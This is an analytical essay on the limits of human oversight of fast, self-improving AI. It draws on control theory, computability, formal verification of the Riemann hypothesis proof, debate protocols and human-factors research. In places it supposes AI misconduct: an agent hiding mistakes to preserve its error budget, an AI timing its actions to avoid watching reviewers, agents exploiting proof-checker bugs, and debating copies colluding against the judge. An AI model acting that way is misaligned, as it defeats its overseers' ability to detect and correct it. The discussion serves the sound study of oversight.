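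In 1966 the engineers Henry Jex, J. D. McDonnell and A. V. Phatak devised the critical tracking task, which tests how much instability a person can manage. The person uses a control stick to keep a marker in the middle of a screen. A computer makes the marker's deviations grow, and gradually raises the growth rate until the person loses control. The score is the growth rate at that moment.

Practised people typically score between about 4 and 7 per second, so they lose control when deviations double every 0.10 to 0.17 seconds. Because *aT* must be below 1, these scores imply a delay of 0.14 to 0.25 seconds, roughly a person's reaction time. Jex and colleagues interpreted the score as a measure of delay. By the data-rate theorem, controlling the marker when deviations grow this fast takes at least 6 to 10 bits a second, close to Zheng and Meister's estimate.

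The same limit explains why people can balance a broom but not a pencil on a fingertip. The tilt of a 1.2-metre stick grows exponentially at a rate of about 3.5 per second, and that of an 18-centimetre pencil at about 9 per second.

No pilot could have flown the X-29 by hand. This experimental jet, first flown in 1984, had forward-swept wings and small control surfaces in front of them instead of on the tail. NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021) calls the design "highly unstable". Computers measured the aircraft's orientation and speed and adjusted its control surfaces up to 40 times a second.

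Smithsonian Magazine reports that the X-29's control surfaces moved so fast that the aircraft looked jittery, but it felt stable to fly. The two X-29s made 422 research flights. Pilots reported excellent control even with the nose pointed 45 degrees above the oncoming air.

Engineers call this arrangement layered control. The computers kept the aircraft steady through a fast inner loop, and the pilot steered it through a slower outer loop. Wang and colleagues describe a similar design by Ashby, in which the inner loop handles routine disturbances and the outer loop changes the limits when the inner loop keeps failing. The outer loop can be slow because the inner loop removes the instability that would otherwise require fast reactions.

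The Tracking premise is therefore false as a general rule. Pilots flew the X-29 without following its 40 corrections a second. For an AI system, software could check every action against fixed limits while people set those limits and review the cases where the AI reaches them.

### Trusting the inner layer

The pilots' lives depended on the inner loop. NASA historian Christian Gelzer told CNN that, according to the engineers, the aircraft would have broken up before the pilot could eject if all three flight computers had failed together.

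To prevent this, the designers used three computers. If one malfunctioned, the other two outvoted it, and if two failed, the aircraft switched to three analogue computers. NASA estimates that total failure is about as likely as mechanical failure in a conventional aircraft.

Voting protects against faults that occur independently. Three computers running the same program with the same mistake would agree on the wrong answer, and so would three copies of one AI model asked to check another model. Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different underlying models wherever a failure would be serious. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, which is harder to establish for AI models than for digital and analogue computers.

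They also propose a form of layered control for AI agents, based on an error budget. If a company wants 99.9% of decisions to be acceptable and its agents make a million a month, it can tolerate

(1 − 0.999) × 1,000,000 = 1,000 bad decisions.

While much of the budget for bad decisions remains, the agents can act more freely. As they use it up, software sends more decisions to people, and when the budget runs out, the agents get no new freedoms. People choose the target, and the software responds at the agents' speed. But somebody has to count the bad decisions correctly, because an agent that hides its mistakes will appear to have plenty of budget left.

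### Where the theorems stop applying

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. The X-29's engineers knew a great deal about how the aircraft would respond to its controls, but an overseer who has learned how one AI behaves may have to learn again when its successor arrives. Corrections that use old readings to predict the AI's present state are only as accurate as the overseer's model of it.

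The calculations also assume that the growth rate stays the same. Suppose errors double once a week, and a review takes a week. The limit for simple correction is 10 days, so the reviewers are fast enough. If the AI then speeds up its own development so that errors double every four days, the limit falls to 5.8 days, and a week-long review is too slow. The reviewers would have to notice the change in the growth rate as well as the errors.

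Real systems are rarely linear. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* notes that the data-rate formula still applies close to a balance point, using the growth rates there. But for nonlinear systems, holding the system near that point, keeping it within a region and recovering from any starting position are fundamentally different problems. A company that has always corrected small errors can't infer that it would recover from a large one.

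Unlike an aircraft, an AI might also react to the way people watch it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a security guard who passes an entrance every 3 minutes and leaves it clear for 2.5. A burglar who needs 2 minutes to break in and starts at a random moment has a one in six chance of success, because he must start in the first 30 seconds of the clear period. A burglar who has studied the guard succeeds every time. An AI that could tell when reviewers were looking, and had a reason to avoid them, would have the same advantage. The theorems would then understate the information an overseer needs.

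In other ways, these results may overstate what oversight requires. They require feedback only for deviations that grow on their own, and an AI's faults may not grow. If each successor had 20% more of some fault than its predecessor, the fault would be about six times as large after ten generations. If each had 20% less, because better systems are also better at finding and fixing faults, only about a tenth would remain, even without human correction. Which case is closer to the truth probably varies from fault to fault, and it matters more for oversight than hardware speed does.

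A company can also pause an AI to review its work, an option a pilot doesn't have with an aircraft in flight. Errors in the development process don't grow during the pause, so reviewers can take a month over work that the AI finished in an hour. The delay limits apply in full only to systems that keep running during the review.

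## What mathematics says about checking a more capable system

Reviewers who pause a system to examine it still need a way to predict what it will do. For some questions about programs, no method gives a correct answer for every program, however long the pause lasts.

### No general test for harm

A program a few lines long can search for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* above 2, for which *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup>, and stop if it finds any. Knowing whether it ever stops means knowing whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Pierre de Fermat wrote the theorem down around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. A procedure that could tell whether any given program eventually stops would have settled the question without Wiles's proof.

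Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, called H, we could write a program D that reads another program's code and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. If H predicts that it would stop, D runs forever. If H predicts that it would run forever, D stops. When D reads its own code, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong about D. Mathematicians therefore call this question, known as the halting problem, undecidable.

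In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. If a question concerns a program's behaviour, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no procedure answers it correctly for all of them. Questions about a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, can still be easy to check.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to harm. They imagine a program that runs another program, such as the Fermat search, and then harms people. If the search is harmless, the combined program does harm only if the search stops. A general test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They conclude that no general procedure can contain a superintelligence, because such a procedure would have to recognise harmful programs.

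The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent or fast the program or its overseer is. The Fermat search isn't intelligent, and the overseer could be a person or a superintelligence with a billion years to think. The result was as true of software in 1962 as it is now, so it can't show that oversight becomes less feasible as AI improves.

It also applies only to arbitrary programs, as Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out. An overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program and can refuse to run doubtful ones. If a checker accepts only programs in which every loop repeats a fixed number of times, it will never accept one that runs forever. It will also reject many harmless programs, but programmers can rewrite them in a form that passes.

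A time limit makes the question decidable. To find out whether a program does something within a million steps, an overseer can simulate those steps. The simulation takes about as long as the program, though, and complexity theorists have proved that no general method can be much faster. An overseer who receives a program with no explanation may therefore need as much computing as the program does. This is a better argument for the Tracking premise than undecidability is, but it fails if whoever wrote the program must also supply evidence that is quick to check.

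### Machines that prove their own rewrites

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-improving machine that would supply such evidence. His Gödel machine starts with axioms describing its hardware, its own code and its goal. Part of the machine searches for proofs about possible changes to the code, including changes to the search itself. The machine changes its code only after proving that making the change now serves the goal better than continuing to search.

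Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found an obstacle to this kind of machine in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. Before it builds a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, it has to prove that any action the axioms prove safe really is safe, because it can't foresee each of the successor's actions.

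A useful parent system cannot prove that every action its successor proves safe is in fact safe, if both reason from the same axioms. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a set of axioms can prove "if these axioms prove S, then S is true", it can already prove S. A parent that could prove this about every claim of safety could therefore prove that every action is safe, including poisoning a reservoir. The parent can avoid this by giving the successor weaker axioms than its own, but then each generation can prove less than the last.

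The obstacle arises only when the parent has to trust all the successor's proofs in advance. An overseer could instead require a proof from the successor with each action and check each proof as it arrives. The overseer would still have to trust the checker's axioms, but people already trust the axioms of ordinary mathematics.

Nobody currently improves AI by proving that each change will help, because such proofs are too hard to find. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code and keeps the changes that do well in tests. Because it relies on tests instead of proofs, it avoids Löb's obstacle but can't guarantee that a change will help.

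### Seventeen million lines

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. If you look for a factor of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order, you succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. If somebody tells you the answer is 83 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication.

Mathematical proofs can have the same advantage if their authors write out every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians write such proofs in languages like Lean, and a program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, without using any information about why the author chose those steps.

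On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, and this determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. If a line contains ten words, reading it at 340 words a minute would take one person

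17,000,000 × 10 ÷ 340 = 500,000 minutes,

which is about 8,300 hours, or just over four years of eight-hour working days. Someone who took 30 seconds to understand each line would need 71 years.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists how long two independent checkers took:

| Way of going through the proof | Time |
|---|---|
| One person, at ordinary reading speed | 4 working years |
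| One person, at 30 seconds a line | 71 working years |
| The checker nanoda, on 80 processor threads | 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| The checker con-leche, on 64 processor threads | 3 minutes 15 seconds |

The checkers' times leave out compiling the source code, which turns it into the file they read.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it, that the code compiles, that it proves the hypothesis as defined and not a similar statement, and that several checkers accept every step. Dozens of people had compiled the code themselves. The communities relied on a definition of about two lines that experts had already examined, from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

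Few people, if any, understood the proof at that point, so mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide to it, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

### Errors in the checker

All this depends on the checkers, which can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known puzzle about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and another checker, nanoda, both accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that two unrelated bugs, one in each program, let the false proof through. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, but the proof was checked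 with a week-old version that lacked the fix. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after their bug was reported.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of extra checkers. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replied that a false proof can still pass only through a different bug in each checker, as long as people keep both up to date.

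AI also makes such bugs easier to find. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says some people feared that AI agents would look for a bug in the checker when a proof was too hard, although he had not seen an agent do this unless asked to. He responded with con-leche, a checker that has been proved never to accept a false theorem. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's kernel then checked the proof.

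An AI therefore built a tool that people used to check an AI's work, but they didn't have to trust Claude, because they could inspect the claim about con-leche and have other programs check its proof. This differs from the circular arrangement that the Delegation premise warns about. The proof still assumes that set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also contain bugs, so Breitner used AI to make a second version in another programming language. Once people have checked one checker this way, they can use it on any number of proofs.

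### Proofs about software

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that an AI should prove that the code it writes is correct. He prefers this to human review because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such proofs used to take experts years, which had been the obstacle.

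In that project, which took a few weeks, Anthropic and a company called Theorem had Claude write proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. They started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which feed a program many inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Claude proved that the programs wouldn't crash on any input under 64 megabytes. Since 64 megabytes is about 512 million bits, there are around 2<sup>512,000,000</sup> such inputs, too many for any amount of testing to cover.

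The proofs are much longer than the programs. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. Reading the whole set would take one person 44 working years at the speed used above.

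EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into a library, on a simplified model of one type of processor running Linux. The proofs don't rule out other kinds of bug, so a library that never crashes could still give the wrong answer or leak a user's passwords.

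### Getting the statement right

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to make sure it is the statement they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knew Lean would notice. But an AI could make the opposite mistake and prove a true statement that looks right but is much weaker than the one people asked for.

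Some statements are so long that they need a lot of checking themselves. A computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, appeared in October 2026. According to the Xena post, the definitions in its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. OpenAI had also released 722 mathematics papers at once, 290 of them with usable Lean statements to compare with the text. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might assume so.

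Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that translating ordinary mathematical writing faithfully into Lean is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. They also found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't match its written proof. The Lean theorem may still be true, but the Lean proof doesn't show that the written one is correct. An overseer who asks an AI both to prove that a design is safe and to explain why should therefore check the explanation separately. As with harm, the impossibility result covers arbitrary texts, and an author can write more precisely.

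Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. This bottleneck is severe for AI successors. No one can yet write "this successor is safe" as a theorem, because nobody has exact definitions of harm or of what the successor would have to do to avoid it. But people can write "this program never opens a network connection" as a theorem, so for now proofs are better suited to the software that confines an AI than to the AI's intentions.

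### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs to what an AI does in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they propose a system with three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the model.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The world model describes how rain, rivers and gate settings change the water level. The specification requires the chance of water going over the top to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. A powerful AI designs the controller and proves that it meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof. Engineers have to approve the model and the specification, but they don't have to trust the AI that designed the controller or understand how it works.

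This would be very useful for overseeing a system that keeps improving. A better controller might need a longer proof, but the same specification and checker would still work, so people wouldn't have to restart their review each time. A proof also covers every situation in the model, including those no tester would think of.

The main objection is that a valid safety proof can fail to protect people if its model of the world leaves out the real danger. In 1963 a landslide fell into the reservoir behind Italy's Vajont dam and pushed a huge wave over the top. The dam stayed standing, but nearly 2,000 people died. A proof that modeled only rain and rivers would have been valid but would have protected nobody. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that we have no model accurate enough to support strong guarantees against the most serious threats from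 AI. To prove that an AI won't help make a dangerous virus, for example, we would have to predict the effects of a DNA sequence on the human body.

Supporters answer that the model can account for uncertainty by listing several possible theories and requiring the AI to be safe under all of them. They would also monitor the real system and switch to a simple backup when it stops behaving as the model predicts. This is convincing for a dam, where the backup might be to lower the water level, but less so for an AI that is designing its successor, because the model would have to cover whatever the successor might later do.

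The proofs of 2026 weaken the objection that proofs this long are impractical to write. They do little to answer Dickson's objection, because proving the Riemann hypothesis requires no model of the world and the software proofs require only a model of a computer.

### Debate

For questions that people can't write as theorems, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested a different approach in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs give different answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI was more truthful and useful. In training, the winner gets a reward and the loser a penalty, so each AI gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

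To see how this helps a slow judge, take a list of 1,024 numbers whose true total is 4,990. The judge has time for only a few sums. Alice says the total is 5,000, and Bob says she is wrong.

1. The judge asks Alice for the totals of the two halves. She says 2,600 and 2,400, which do add up to 5,000.
2. Bob says that the first half is wrong.
3. Alice has to split that half into two quarters, and Bob again chooses the one he thinks is wrong.
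4. After ten rounds they are down to a single number. Alice says it is 47, the judge looks it up, and it is 37.

The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions. Alice couldn't avoid being caught, because a wrong total always has at least one wrong part. If she had been honest, Bob's objections would have led to a number that matched her claim.

The same method works for long computations. Suppose Alice claims that a program with a billion steps ends with a certain answer. She writes down what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and Bob chooses the half he disputes. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 30 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The judge has to read the contents of the memory at each round, so the memory must be small, but the computation can be very long. A computer with 1,000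 bits of memory can run for up to 2<sup>1,000</sup> steps before it repeats a state, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, and 1,000 rounds are enough to settle a dispute about a computation of that length.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge whose time is limited in the same way can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. If the judge could only check one AI's written answer, it could settle only problems in the class NP, which includes factoring numbers. PSPACE contains all of NP and also problems such as finding the winner of many board games, where a good move has to work against every possible reply.

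The theorem's weak point is its assumption of perfect players. Alice has to know the halfway state of a computation with 2<sup>1,000</sup> steps to describe it, and no real AI could work it out step by step. The theorem shows that the judge's slowness isn't the obstacle, but it doesn't establish that an honest AI of realistic ability would win.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) describes a way for an honest AI to lose a debate. For example, a physicist who receives a 1,000-page design for a perpetual-motion machine knows that it won't work, but she may not be able to say which page contains the mistake.

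In a debate, Alice could deliberately make an argument like this. She argues for a false claim in 1,000 plausible steps, at least one of which is flawed, and even she may not know which. Bob knows that the claim is false, but he has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a flawed step to dispute. The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever an argument is long, because then Bob could defeat sound arguments too. Bob didn't have this problem with the list of numbers because he could add up each half himself.

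*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses part of this problem. Its method requires the honest AI to be able to do the task as an explicit series of steps, each either a calculation or a small judgement that a person could make. Both sides then argue about that series, so a dishonest AI can't choose a more confusing one. The honest AI needs little more computing than it takes to do the task once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task.

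Suppose a review of an AI's training code consists of 10,000 small questions, such as whether a function does what its description says. One AI answers them all, another disputes one of the answers, and a person rules only on the disputed answer. The person would have about the same amount of work if there were a million questions. But people sometimes disagree or make mistakes, so the final result must not depend too heavily on any one judgement. The method also can't handle knowledge that an AI can't set out in steps. For example, a model trained on billions of documents might correctly suspect that a plan is dangerous without being able to give its reasons step by step.

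In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore changed what the second AI has to do. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover wins by showing that these probabilities are wrong. If the estimator believes that one of 1,000 steps is false but can't tell which, it can give each a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all true is

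0.999<sup>1,000</sup> = 0.37.

The estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw.

An honest prover could face the same doubt, because a sound argument with 1,000 fragile steps may look just like an unsound one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the true answer has a stable argument, meaning that its conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. An average of 1,000 measurements is stable because one bad measurement hardly affects it, but a chain of 1,000 deductions is not. Under this assumption, an honest AI can win with about as much computing as its opponent. Nobody knows how many of the important questions about a successor have stable arguments.

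All three versions of debate also assume that the AIs compete, but two copies of one model might learn to cooperate against the judge. Training might also never produce the honest strategy, even where a theorem shows that it would win. Marie Buhl and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), add that debate can at best make an AI honest most of the time. They therefore restrict their argument to work in which occasional errors are tolerable, which might not include decisions about a successor.

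### What people still have to follow

To check the Riemann proof, people had to follow a short definition and a few programs, not 17 million lines of reasoning. The Tracking premise is therefore false wherever people can state exactly what they want and the AI can prove that it has delivered it. Checking a thousand times more reasoning would take more computers, but the statement would stay the same length. People still have to read the statements themselves, though, and they will fall behind if AIs produce new theorems and programs faster than people can read their statements.

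The Delegation premise is also false as a general claim, since people can examine a proof checker once and then rely on it to check work they could never read. The premise may still hold for judgements about a successor's aims, which nobody can yet state as a theorem. Debate could extend delegation to some of those judgements, but only if the AIs compete honestly and the right answers have arguments that still hold despite small errors. We can't learn from mathematics how often real models and judges meet those conditions.

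## Studies of people supervising machines faster than themselves

Proofs and debates can reduce how much of a job people have to check, but someone still has to notice the alarm, read the statement or rule on the disputed step. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people do this kind of work, mostly with watchkeepers, pilots and drivers.

### Watching for something rare

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth described an experiment in which people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps. They reliably missed more jumps after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed this decline, but urging them to pay special attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed.

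Vigilance typically declines within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% drop in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

Researchers disagree about what changes as watchers tire. They may become worse at telling real signals from false ones, or may distinguish them just as well but become more reluctant to report what they see. Experiments in the 1960s supported both explanations. Klein and Feltmate add that someone who daydreams or looks away for a while produces much the same results. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that the cause is still unsettled after more than 75 years of research. The cause matters to a company that employs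 reviewers, because it could cure reluctance by rewarding people for raising doubts, but a reviewer who can no longer see the problem needs a rest.

Rare faults are also harder to catch. In another experiment from the 1960s, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. Rows with a larger disc made up between 2% and 36% of the total, and the rarer they were, the smaller the share of them that people reported. People reviewing an AI that seldom makes serious mistakes are in a similar position to those who saw the fewest larger discs. If one change in 1,000 has a serious fault and a reviewer reads 50 changes a day, the reviewer will meet a fault about once every 20 working days.

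One remedy is to plant known faults, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. This makes faults less rare and gives reviewers the feedback that helped Mackworth's watchers. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI research, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage experiments and checks whether the company's oversight catches it.

### Relying on a machine that is usually right

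*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, defines automation bias as a person's tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It leads people to miss problems because the machine didn't flag them, or to follow wrong recommendations even when other evidence contradicts them.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on people monitoring automated systems in 2010. In one of the best known, which Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993, people did three simulated flight tasks at once. One task was to monitor an automatic system that dealt with engine faults but sometimes missed them. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others. Those with the constant system missed far more of its failures. People who only had to monitor the system caught nearly all the failures.

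The people who missed failures were focusing on the tasks that seemed to need attention, which is usually sensible. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners make these errors, and that training and instructions don't prevent them. A company is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by telling its engineers to read more carefully.

Making people answerable for their decisions might work better. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question AI researchers, without AI help, about work the researchers have approved. They expect the prospect of an audit to make researchers check more, and cite a 1996 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked automated systems more and made fewer errors.

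An experiment with pilots gives this plan weaker support. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so an auditor should compare a reviewer's account with a record of what the reviewer opened.

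### Taking back control

Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, and then signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 82 metres in that time. The averages for individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and in most experiments a few drivers took much longer than the rest.

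After responding to an automated car's request to take over, a driver still has to regain control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured both steps in 540 takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to respond and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, and the slowest needed 21.2 seconds for the second step. The averages add up to about 7 seconds, in which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 210 metres.

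Drivers need more time to understand a situation than to react to it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* compares experiments that gave drivers different amounts of warning. Drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, and drivers in a separate experiment understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. A quick response to an alarm is therefore poor evidence that the person understands the situation. But Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm, so more warning isn't always better.

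Some designs give the driver too little time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars at the limits of their automation, and the cars requested a takeover about half a second before leaving the lane. The average driver in Liang and colleagues' review would have needed about five times as long.

People who have stopped taking part in decisions also lose track of the situation, which psychologists call being out of the loop. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a computer adviser for navigation decisions and then made it fail. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the computer took longer to recover than those who had made them by hand. An engineer who returns to an AI's project only when something breaks is in a similar position, but may have weeks of decisions to reconstruct.

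### The hardest moments and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why these problems get worse as machines get better. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks, which tend to be the difficult ones. People then have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, after long periods without practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that early automated plants depended on operators who had learned the work by doing it manually, and that their successors would never have that experience.

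Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or takes more into account, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge thought this task was impossible when a company had brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help stops people from acquiring the skills they need to supervise it. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise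 while boosting today's productivity*.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is what a reviewer has to do. Shen and Tamkin think the group without the assistant did better because they had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing to it.

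The way people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| They asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| It repeatedly found or checked for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| They asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
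| They asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| It wrote the code, then they asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who were already better learners may have used it differently. The study also lasted about an hour and tested people on something new to them, so it doesn't measure whether an experienced engineer loses skill over a year of approving an AI's work, which is closer to what Bainbridge feared.

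In the first of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did. A company that requires its staff to review code unaided may have trouble enforcing that rule.

### Markets that moved too fast

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) reports that some shares lost nearly all their value and others rose more than a thousandfold. People couldn't step in quickly enough, so they cancelled some of the trades afterwards.

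US regulators traced the start of the 2010 flash crash to a fund selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts. Its program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored the price. When other programs began trading the contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* cautions that so many programs and people were reacting to each other that it is hard to isolate any one trader's contribution. But the fund's program ran for about 20 minutes, and in principle someone who understood what it was doing could have stopped it.

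Some sudden price moves end too quickly for a person to intervene. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 such moves in US share prices from 2006 to 2011. In each, the price changed by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten steps in the same direction. They published the work in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

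One of the market crashes that Johnson and colleagues show took 25 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues found that price moves shorter than about 650 milliseconds followed a different pattern from longer ones, and concluded that at these timescales markets enter an "all-machine phase" in which people no longer influence prices.

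Braun and colleagues dispute that explanation. They examined 5,529 similar events from 2007 and 2008, and in almost 60% of them a single large order moved the price by at least 0.5%. A person could have placed such an order, so many of the events didn't need a chain reaction between machines. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, which makes it harder to tell what happened. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which extends the comparison to 2014 and 2021, describes the causes as still controversial. The dispute matters less for oversight, because a person can't react within 25 milliseconds to stop a crash, whatever caused it.

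### Warnings that nobody acted on

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, or roughly $170,000 a second. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that a technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers. Orders meant for the new software triggered an old, unused function on that server. The function sent millions of orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

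Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff had time to act but did not understand what was wrong. While looking for the cause, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

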